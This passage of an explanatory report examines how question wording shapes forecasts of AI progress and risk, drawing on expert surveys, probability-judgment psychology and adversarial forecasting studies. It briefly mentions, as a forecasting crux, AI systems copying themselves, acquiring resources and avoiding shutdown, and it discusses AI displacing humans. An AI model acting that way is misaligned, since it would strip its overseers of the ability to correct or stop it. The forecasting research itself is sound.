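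The choice between a mean and a median changes the results much more. In the fixed-year half of the 2023 survey, the mean chance of HLMI within ten years was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10, because a minority gave high answers. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he examined, with the median below the mean in the early years and above it later. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues used a third method, taking the median shape and the median scale across respondents. This produced a steeper curve than averaging did, but both methods put the 50 per cent date close to 2060. Analysts who agree on that date can therefore still report quite different probabilities for 2030.

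The years can't usefully be averaged directly because a few people gave enormous numbers. In the fixed-probability half, these answers raised the mean time to a 50 per cent chance of HLMI to 1,310 years.

### Every task or every occupation

Forecasts differ much more between HLMI, which concerns every task, and "full automation of labour", which is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. In each survey, the organisers randomly assigned researchers to questions about one or the other.

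| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2025 | 2036 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 2029 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | – | – |

The last row comes from the survey behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers have kept the questions almost identical between surveys, so the dates are comparable, and they kept every framing after the early surveys showed that framing mattered.

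Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, yet researchers put it decades later in all four surveys. Grace and colleagues' report on the 2023 survey lists several ways the questions may differ. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the later date for full automation might reflect fears of war or some other catastrophe. The 2023 answers make this unlikely to be the main cause. In the fixed-year half, researchers gave HLMI a mean chance of 18.3 per cent within ten years and full automation 6.0 per cent. If HLMI brings full automation with it and a disruption would always prevent both, the chance of avoiding a disruption can be no more than 6.0 ÷ 18.3, or 33 per cent. Researchers would therefore have to think a science-stopping catastrophe at least 67 per cent likely within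 a decade.

Some respondents may have misread the occupation question. They might have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or assumed that employers must actually replace their workers. 80,000 Hours' suggestion that people were thinking of jobs like the priesthood would also imply a misreading. The organisers told both groups to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, so anyone who predicted later full automation because congregations will want human priests was answering a different question.

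The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the question about full automation, researchers estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences. Researchers who answered the HLMI question were not prompted to think about the hardest cases. If the earlier questions caused the later forecasts for full automation, then full automation is the same event as HLMI and the gap is a framing effect, though the word "occupation" may have had little effect.

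The organisers changed the definition, the assumption about science and the preceding questions all at once, so the experiment shows only their combined effect and can't be used to choose between these explanations. Still, the definitions are nearly identical, which makes it hard to believe that researchers were describing events 56 to 104 years apart. Framing and misreading together probably account for most of the gap.

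Adamczewski treats the questions as two measures of one event and combines the answers. Using medians, he gets a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. He also found that other writers have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the later date for full automation, so most readers see only the HLMI date. The combined figure takes both dates into account, but it is hard to interpret if some respondents had two different events in mind.

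For 2030, the gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts is small in percentage points but large as a ratio. In the pooled 2023 results, HLMI reaches 10 per cent in 2027 and 20 per cent in 2031, so it is at roughly 17 per cent by 2030. Full automation doesn't reach 10 per cent until 2037. The fixed-year answers, which don't depend on a fitted curve, give means of 18 per cent for HLMI and 6 per cent for full automation by 2033, with medians of 10 and 0. Asking about occupations instead of tasks, together with the other differences between the questions, therefore lowers the mean by 12 points. In the EEAI survey, the average member of the public was only about 3 points above the average expert on the rapid scenario. The effect of wording within one group can therefore be far larger than the difference between groups, although wording would change that difference only if the groups reacted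 to it unequally.

The table also shows that, despite the much-reported shift to earlier dates, researchers' forecast for 2030 barely changed, though they gave HLMI a higher probability by the middle of the century. Between 2016 and 2023 the 50 per cent date came forward by 14 years, but the 10 per cent date moved from 2025 to 2027. A straight line between the 10 and 50 per cent dates gives about 16 per cent by 2030 in both surveys.

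### Extinction, percentages and odds

Answers to three versions of a question about human extinction are a clearer case of inconsistency. In 2023, some researchers estimated the chance that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause such an outcome. A third group answered the first version with "within the next 100 years" added.

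| Version | Researchers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Researchers gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely. A difference in means this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for AI advances in general. Describing how an event might happen apparently makes it seem more likely, and the label "transformative AI" may have had the same effect on forecasts of extreme economic growth in the follow-up to the XPT.

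The number of options may also affect answers. The 2023 respondents divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist. Yet its mean was 9 per cent, well below the 16.2 per cent mean for a question about AI-caused extinction alone. This wasn't a randomised comparison of the two formats, and the median was 5 per cent in both, but the gap in means is a reason for caution when comparing a scenario's share of 100 per cent, as in LEAP and the EEAI survey, with the answer to a question about a single event.

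Some changes of wording have little or no effect. Grace and colleagues also tested two definitions of AI safety research, one of which added work on biased AI systems as an example. The 1,329 researchers gave safety research almost exactly the same priority under both definitions (p = 0.56).

The most extreme result comes from an experiment reported with the XPT, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Some answered in percentages, while others saw the odds of various rare events and answered as odds of "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the second group's estimates were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude.

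This experiment also changed more than one thing, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the odds format from that of the examples. The format makes tiny probabilities easy to write, and the examples show what they mean. Both matter most for small probabilities. People who answer in whole percentages have no option between 0 and 1, so they may write "1 per cent" for both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. If they think an event is 15 per cent likely, they lose almost no precision by writing "1 in 7", and learning the odds of a lightning strike gives them little reason to change their estimate.

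Most forecasts of the rapid scenario for 2030 lie between 5 and 30 per cent, where this effect should be modest. It is more of a concern for the strictest proxies. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, and many AI researchers gave a zero per cent chance of full automation within ten years. People who gave the same answer at these low levels could hold beliefs that differ by a factor of 100 or more.

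AI researchers may be less susceptible to this effect than college graduates, since they work with numbers. But one common concern AI Impacts lists about its survey is that people unused to probabilities may write 5 per cent when they mean something like 0.01 per cent. Grace and colleagues argue that examples of other risks would be unlikely to lower researchers' estimates radically, because those who had thought more about AI's effects gave higher figures. In 2023, 71 per cent of those who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little about it. This is weak evidence, because people who already worry about AI are likely to think about it more, and thinking about AI is not the same as comparing it with rarer dangers.

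### The missing comparison between groups

The timeline experiments all tested AI researchers, and the odds experiment tested college graduates on a different subject. None of them gave two versions of the same timeline question to experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP surveys all three groups, but the Forecasting Research Institute has compared them using only one version of each question. Connacher Murphy said the institute was running framing tests within LEAP, and these could eventually provide the missing comparison.

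Wording experiments on researchers alone can only suggest how format might distort comparisons with other groups. In GovAI's 2018 poll, for example, the public expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) decades before researchers did. The public had answered only in the fixed-year format, while the researchers' date pooled both formats. Researchers give later dates when asked about fixed years, so the difference in format can't explain the gap, which would have been wider if all the researchers had used the public's format.

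The risk is greater for 2030 because the groups' forecasts are so close together. In the worked example, changing only the format, from fixed-year to fixed-probability, raised a typical AI researcher's forecast from 8 to 15 per cent. Suppose superforecasters, who are used to giving probabilities for fixed dates, would answer 10 per cent in either format. Their forecast would then be higher than the researchers' in a fixed-year survey and lower in a fixed-probability survey, although neither group's beliefs had changed.

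## Psychological research on why wording moves probabilities, and for whom

AI Impacts' experiments show that question format changes AI researchers' forecasts, but not why, or whether it would change other people's forecasts as much. Psychologists have studied both questions since the 1970s, mostly by asking doctors, students and paid volunteers to judge illnesses, the weather or a job application, so applying their results to AI forecasts takes some guesswork.

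### Descriptions that list more possibilities

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When someone weighs one description against another:

judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

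People usually judge "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" more likely than "death in an accident", even though both cover the same deaths. Listing kinds of accident, which psychologists call unpacking, raises the estimate because it reminds people of accidents they had overlooked and draws attention to the others.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who all read the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus three more named diagnoses. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100 per cent. With the short list, the doctors gave "none of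 the above" 50 per cent on average. With the long list, "none of the above" and the three added diagnoses together got 69 per cent. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

The effect can be larger. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff of international accounting firms judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely after the researchers split it into four that together covered the same possibilities.

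Unpacking may partly explain why AI researchers gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction through AI advances in general. The general wording leaves people to think of the possible routes themselves, and they may miss some. But support theory mainly predicts that people's probabilities for the separate routes will add up to more than their probability for the general outcome. Giving a single route a higher probability than the general outcome is a more serious inconsistency, closer to the "conjunction fallacy", in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer statement that has to be true if the story is.

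The rapid scenario for 2030 doesn't fit the theory neatly either. It lists abilities that AI would have all at once, not alternative ways for one event to happen, so each addition should make the full description less likely. Vivid details could still make it feel more plausible, but the slow and moderate scenarios also run to several paragraphs, which should cancel much of that effect. The doctors' answers are more relevant to Bouchard's complaint that LEAP offers no option for a future in which progress nearly stops. Adding diagnoses to the list lowered the probabilities doctors gave to those already on it, and adding a fourth scenario might do the same to the existing three.

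### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argued that people lean towards giving each possibility they have in mind an equal chance, and that wording can change how many possibilities they consider. A person who knows nothing about next week's weather might give Sunday a one-in-seven chance of being the hottest day. Asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, the same person may think of only two outcomes, yes and no, and start from one in two.

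Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, summarise the original results. In the first study, 49 per cent of answers matched the equal share exactly when the wording suggested a long list of possibilities, compared with 19 per cent when it suggested only two. Wording also affected answers when people had some relevant information. In another study, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chance of success. Their median estimate was 40 per cent when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23 per cent when it suggested more.

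Those samples were small, with 73 people in the study of the job candidate. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans from the online platform Prolific. They again found the effect, though weaker, in most of the probability questions, including the one about the candidate. They found no consistent support for it in one of the weather-style questions or in a study of real choices.

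When a survey prints its options, there is less doubt about how many possibilities people have in mind. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's answers lean towards equal shares in this case too. They suggest that people start from an equal split and adjust it too little for what they know. The doctors' average answers look much like an equal split. On the long list of six options, equal shares would give gastroenteritis 17 per cent and the four options beyond the two original diagnoses 67 per cent in total. The doctors' averages were 16 and 69 per cent. This doesn't prove that individual doctors split their answers evenly, because averages can hide strong opposing opinions.

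Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, modelled the pull as a weighted average. In its simplest form:

reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w ÷ number of options

The weight w is 0 for someone who reports exactly what they believe, and 1 for someone who splits the total evenly whatever they believe. Suppose that two groups both give rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and have to divide 100 per cent among three scenarios. If w is 0.1 in group A and 0.4 in group B, they report:

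group A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 33.3% = 12.3%

group B: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 33.3% = 19.3%

The weights are invented to show how people with the same beliefs could give different answers. Neither the weights nor the results are estimates for real respondents, even though group B's result is close to the public's median of 19 per cent in the EEAI survey.

The size of this artificial gap depends on the number of options. In the next table, the belief stays at 10 per cent and both weights are unchanged.

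| Number of options | Group A reports | Group B reports | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (rapid or not) | 14% | 26% | 12 |
| 3 | 12.3% | 19.3% | 7 |
| 4 | 11.5% | 16% | 4.5 |
| 6 | 10.7% | 12.7% | 2 |

A yes-or-no question would therefore make the groups look further apart than the three scenarios do, and adding Bouchard's fourth option would make them look closer, although the groups still hold the same belief in each case.

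The formula also limits how strong the pull can be, because a person with a weight of w must give each of three scenarios a probability of at least w ÷ 3. In the EEAI survey, a quarter of the public and a quarter of the experts gave the rapid scenario 5 per cent or less, so their weights must have been 0.15 or below. If the pull raised either group's average by much, it must have acted mainly on the other three-quarters of that group.

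That limit depends on the formula being right. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, describes a person who wants to report something close to their belief but also prefers to remain noncommittal. The model leads to a different rule:

reported probability = belief^λ ÷ (sum of belief^λ over all the options)

λ = 1 means accurate reporting and λ = 0 means equal shares. With λ at 0.5, someone who believes in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios at 40, 50 and 10 per cent would report 19 per cent for rapid, almost the same as group B. The two formulas differ more for people who consider rapid progress very unlikely. Someone who gives it 1 per cent and splits the rest evenly would report 14 per cent under the first formula with w = 0.4, but less than 7 per cent under the second with λ = 0.5. So if Suleymanov is right, low answers are weaker evidence against a strong pull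 towards equal shares.

When Suleymanov applied the model to an experiment on coin flips, the strength of the pull seemed to vary with how the outcomes were grouped. For some groupings, assuming no pull gave a better fit. An estimate of the pull's strength from one question may therefore be wrong for another, even if the same people answer both.

### Numbers on the page and "fifty-fifty"

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, examined the rules of thumb people use to judge uncertain things. One of the best known is anchoring, which means starting from an available number and moving too little away from it. In an experiment described in the 1974 version of the paper, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45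 per cent among those who saw 65.

Anchoring is harder to identify in AI surveys than in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, because the numbers in AI surveys contain some information about AI, while the wheel's number contained none about the United Nations. A member of the public who moved towards the LEAP figures shown in the EEAI survey might have been anchoring, which would be a mistake, or sensibly deferring to people who know more. Either would narrow the reported gap between the public and experts.

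People also anchor on their own earlier answers. Prava and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, modelled experts' answers as a mixture of their beliefs, an equal split of probability across the options, and two anchors from previous questions. LEAP asks for low, middle and high estimates of the same quantity, so carryover could make people's ranges too narrow. The public gave narrower ranges than experts on LEAP's questions, which is consistent with more carryover but could also reflect overconfidence.

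People sometimes answer "50 per cent" when they mean that they have no idea. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that these people are using the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" without its numerical meaning. In later work with colleagues, they found fewer of these answers when people could see a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. A few such answers can distort an average. If one person in ten says 50 per cent to mean "no idea" and everyone else averages 10 per cent, the group's mean rises to 14 per cent, while its median may hardly change.

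In GovAI's 2018 poll of Americans, the median probability of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 was 54 per cent, which may reflect a habit of answering "fifty-fifty". At most half of the respondents can have given that answer for every date, though, because at least half gave about 88 per cent or more for 2068. The habit is less of a problem when people divide 100 per cent among three scenarios, because they can't give 50 to all of them.

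### The length of the time window

The chance that a government will fall within six months should usually be clearly higher than the chance that it will fall within three, but people often give nearly the same answer to both questions. This is an example of "scope insensitivity", which means paying too little attention to the size of a quantity, here the length of time.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test of whether forecasters adjust their probabilities to a question's time frame. Barbara Mellers, who ran the forecasting tournament team with Tetlock, asked how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months or within six. Ordinary forecasters in the tournament gave it a 40 per cent chance within three months and 41 per cent within six. Superforecasters gave it 15 and 24 per cent.

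If the risk had been the same in each three-month period, a forecaster who said 15 per cent for the first three months should have said 28 per cent (1 − 0.85²) for six months, and one who said 40 per cent should have said 64 per cent. The superforecasters therefore came much closer to consistency than the others did, though the risk may not have been constant.

Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Redelmeier and colleagues asked each of 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about one randomly assigned possible outcome for a 67-year-old man with a heart attack.

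| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, yet the averages add up to 164 per cent. Each physician seems to have concentrated on the period in the question and neglected the rest of the timeline. The total exceeded 100 per cent only when a question left several alternatives unmentioned. When medical students judged either the man's chance of surviving the hospital stay or his chance of dying during it, the averages were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to 99.

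A survey that asks only about 2030 can lead to the same mistake. Respondents may judge whether transformative AI will arrive "soon", and might have given a similar probability for 2035. Asking one person about several dates makes the inconsistency easier to notice, although some respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey still gave lower probabilities for later dates.

Scope insensitivity can't by itself explain why AI researchers gave later dates for HLMI in the fixed-year format. It should flatten their answers, giving near dates too much probability and distant dates too little. But in 2023 the median fixed-year answers were lower at 10, 20 and 40 years than the fixed-probability answers implied. A pull towards "fifty-fifty" doesn't explain the later dates either, because it would have raised the median answers for the first two dates, which were 10 and 30 per cent.

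### Who is more susceptible

Superforecasters have a better forecasting record than experts or the public. In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues gave laboratory tasks to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters, and undergraduates who had never forecast. Some tasks tested whether people's judgements obeyed the rules of probability and logic, and others tested whether people gave similar answers to similar problems. The superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups.

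Superforecasters are less susceptible to wording effects, but they aren't immune. In the follow-up to the XPT, they gave extreme growth a slightly higher probability by 2070 when it was labelled "transformative AI" than by 2100 when it wasn't. The laboratory tasks and the Assad questions also differ greatly from forecasts of a technology that nobody has seen.

The effect of wording on domain experts depends on what their expertise covers. Fox and Clemen found that the pull towards equal shares weakens as people know more about the subject, but they also found it among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping others state probabilities. Suleymanov lists earlier evidence of the same kind of bias among professional forecasters, lawyers, doctors, restaurant managers and car mechanics. Options traders made consistent choices when they knew the odds, but when they didn't,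 their choices depended on how the outcomes were grouped.

AI experts' knowledge of current systems should help them judge whether household robots will improve by 2030, but it may help less with choosing between three broad descriptions of the future. Unlike doctors, who learn how earlier patients fared, AI researchers have no earlier arrival of AGI to learn from. The AI Impacts experiments show that question wording can strongly affect forecasts even from researchers who know the field.

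The public is probably the most susceptible to wording on average, partly because many people are less comfortable with numbers. In *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006), Ellen Peters and colleagues asked people to rate students' work after seeing exam results as either the percentage of correct answers or the percentage of wrong ones. The format affected less numerate people more. This gain-or-loss framing effect may not predict how people divide 100 per cent among scenarios. People willing to complete a questionnaire as long as the EEAI survey may also be more comfortable with numbers than most Americans.

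A modest difference in susceptibility could account for the gap between the public and experts on the rapid scenario. If both groups in the EEAI survey believed this scenario had a 15 per cent chance and the experts reported that exactly, a weight of 0.16 on equal shares would raise the public's answer to about 18 per cent, its actual average. Most of the extra 3 points would come from the moderate scenario, which would fall from about 47 per cent to 45. That pattern alone would not prove that the format caused the gap, since members of the public who really expected faster progress could also move a few points from "moderate" to "rapid".

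## Studies that trace disagreement to its sources

Differences in question wording could produce a gap of a few percentage points between groups that agree about AI. Whether wording explains an observed gap depends on how much the groups disagree about AI itself, which some researchers have tried to measure directly. They have had opponents spend weeks debating a question both sides accepted, asked for forecasts that assume some earlier event has happened, and split the spread of a group's forecasts into parts.

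### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

Experts in the XPT thought human extinction from AI this century much more likely than superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants were new to the topic and that a few months of debate, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't enough.

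The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a follow-up on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The team recruited 22 people for their strong disagreement. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

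Both camps forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below 1 million. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

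The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent. The sceptics' arguments did not necessarily cause that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Similar stubbornness appears in disputes outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said when asked whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34 per cent described some change, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

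### Why the cruxes closed so little of the gap

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the catastrophe. Most will be resolved by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux in two ways. The "value of information" is how much a person should expect their forecast to change once they know the answer. The "value of discrimination" is how much the answer should change the difference between two people's forecasts. The team reported each score as a percentage of its maximum, which for the value of information is the score for learning whether the catastrophe happens.

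Their report illustrates a fairly informative crux with two imaginary people, one from each camp. The table presents the two examples as if they concerned the same event, which both people consider 20 per cent likely.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| If the event happens | 6.2% | 3.4% | 2.8 |
| If it doesn't happen | 29.7% | 0.4% | 29.3 |
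| Average, weighted by probability | 25% | 1% | 24 |

The last row equals the first because a consistent person's forecast today must be the weighted average of the forecasts they might hold later. If they already knew that the answer would raise their forecast, they should raise it now. The event would almost close the gap if it happened, but it is more likely not to happen, which would widen the gap, so the expected gap stays at 24 points. Two people can expect an event to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is.

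This helps to explain why even the best cruxes were expected to do little to narrow the disagreement. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group will find, before 2030, that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics had not found theoretical arguments for AI risk persuasive, but a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned participants would worry less if years of further progress passed without one. Even so, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were even weaker cruxes.

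The two camps agreed that very capable AI is likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI will outperform humans cognitively in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

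Rosenberg and colleagues found four main disagreements behind these figures:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The camps also differed in their more general assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Their forecasts were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI will cause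 extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent.

### What long discussion rules out

The gap of 20 points that remained after eight weeks is strong evidence of real disagreement. If it had come purely from wording, most of it should have disappeared by then, because everyone forecast the same precisely defined event and had time to ask what the definition meant. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so not many people can have misunderstood the other side.

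The gap in percentage points is more reliable than the ratio. The concerned group's 20 per cent is about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, but the experiment on college graduates that Grace and colleagues cite suggests that such small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. With another format the sceptics might have said 0.001 per cent or 1 per cent, but the gap would still have been 19 or 20 points.

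Some ambiguity remained even here. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader asked whether AI would count as having "displaced" humans if people deferred to AI advisers who represented their interests. If the camps pictured different things, the gap between their dates of 2045 and 2450 may not reflect the true size of their disagreement. The institute says that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

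The study provides much less evidence about forecasts for 2030. The team selected people for their disagreement, so the gap between the camps doesn't measure how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are. No members of the public took part. People can also disagree about extinction by 2100 but agree about AI in 2030, and experts and superforecasters in the XPT often did agree in their forecasts of short-term progress.

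A modest framing effect could account for the 3-point gap between the public and experts on the EEAI survey's rapid scenario, but not for the 20-point gap between the camps. The collaboration also didn't test a second question format. Discussion can clear up what a question means, but it may not remove a habit such as leaning towards equal probabilities for each option, because people don't know they have it.

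### Forecasts that assume an earlier event

A forecast about transformative AI usually depends on several steps, and asking people to assume that one has happened can show where they disagree. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress will speed up threefold before 2029, perhaps because AI takes over much of the research.

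They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. Training a model with twice the computing power and algorithms that need half as much for the same result counts as a fourfold increase. Effective compute would have to grow in some two-year period by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

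| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The condition about month-long projects reduced the gap from 12 points to 2.5, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about whether AI will soon be able to do such projects. This looks like a real difference in belief, because a framing effect that raised the experts' first answer should have raised their second too.

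METR concludes that watching whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement. Judging by the medians, this is true only if AI succeeds. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of their estimates after a success and after a failure, weighted by how likely they think each is. A superforecaster who would go up from 8 to 18 per cent after a success therefore has to go below 8 after a failure. An expert who would go up only from 20 to 20.5 would fall only slightly, unless they are almost certain that AI will succeed. If the superforecaster thinks success 30 per cent likely and the expert 50 per cent, their estimates after a failure should be 3.7 and 19.5 per cent, almost 16 points apart. This is only a rough guide, because the medians of such small groups don't have to behave like one person's beliefs.

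Other conditions were less helpful. Assuming that AI outscores humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, hardly changed the forecasts, because many participants already expected this by 2027. Assuming that a panel of experts agrees AI can replace human researchers, the experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful, perhaps because they thought the panel could be wrong.

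The groups disagreed most about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors, so the low forecasts stayed low. Tripling 0.3 per cent gives 0.9 per cent, while tripling 18 per cent gives 54 per cent.

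Part of this gap may come from how people read the condition. In their written explanations, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas superforecasters were split. METR calls the results only suggestive, partly because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The experts were also unusual in that all of them had experience forecasting AI trends and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

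### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Karger and colleagues used the EEAI survey's forecasts under each scenario to check, with a larger sample, whether people's economic forecasts differ because their expectations about AI differ. Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025, after comparing published growth forecasts, that forecasters disagreed about AI rather than economics.

Karger and colleagues tested this with the law of total variance. Variance measures how spread out a set of values is, and its square root is the standard deviation. If each possible outcome belongs to one of several scenarios, then:

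total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Their appendix illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth. "Other" combines the slow and moderate scenarios, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth if other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% (0.9) | 2.0% (0.6) |
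| B | 10% | 6.0% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

The average chance of the rapid scenario is 25 per cent. Forecaster A counts for more in the combined rapid forecast, with a weight of 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10), or 80 per cent, because A considers that scenario likelier. The combined forecasts are then 7.6 per cent growth if progress is rapid and 2.24 per cent if it isn't. This gives:

between scenarios: 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39

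within scenarios: 0.25 × 1.45 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.66

The variance between scenarios is 89 per cent of the total variance of 6.05. Applying the law again splits each part into individual forecasters' uncertainty and the disagreement between them. For example, the two probabilities of rapid progress, 0.40 and 0.10, are each 0.15 away from their average. Disagreement about rapid progress therefore contributes (7.6 − 2.24)² × 0.15², or 0.65, which is 11 per cent of the total.

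Real economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 look very different from the example.

| Source of variance | Example | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% |

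Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress made up less than 1 per cent of the variance in every group's forecasts of each of the five economic outcomes, for both 2030 and 2050. Disagreement about what happens within a scenario sometimes made up far more, such as 39.7 per cent of the variance in economists' forecasts of the share of Americans in the labour force in 2050. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that people disagree mainly about what capable AI will do to the economy.

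Economists still disagree about AI. The middle half of their probabilities for the rapid scenario ran from 6.7 to 20 per cent, a threefold difference. This disagreement hardly shows up in the decomposition because the method multiplies it by the square of the difference in growth between scenarios. That difference is 5.4 percentage points in the example but only about 1 point in the economists' forecasts.

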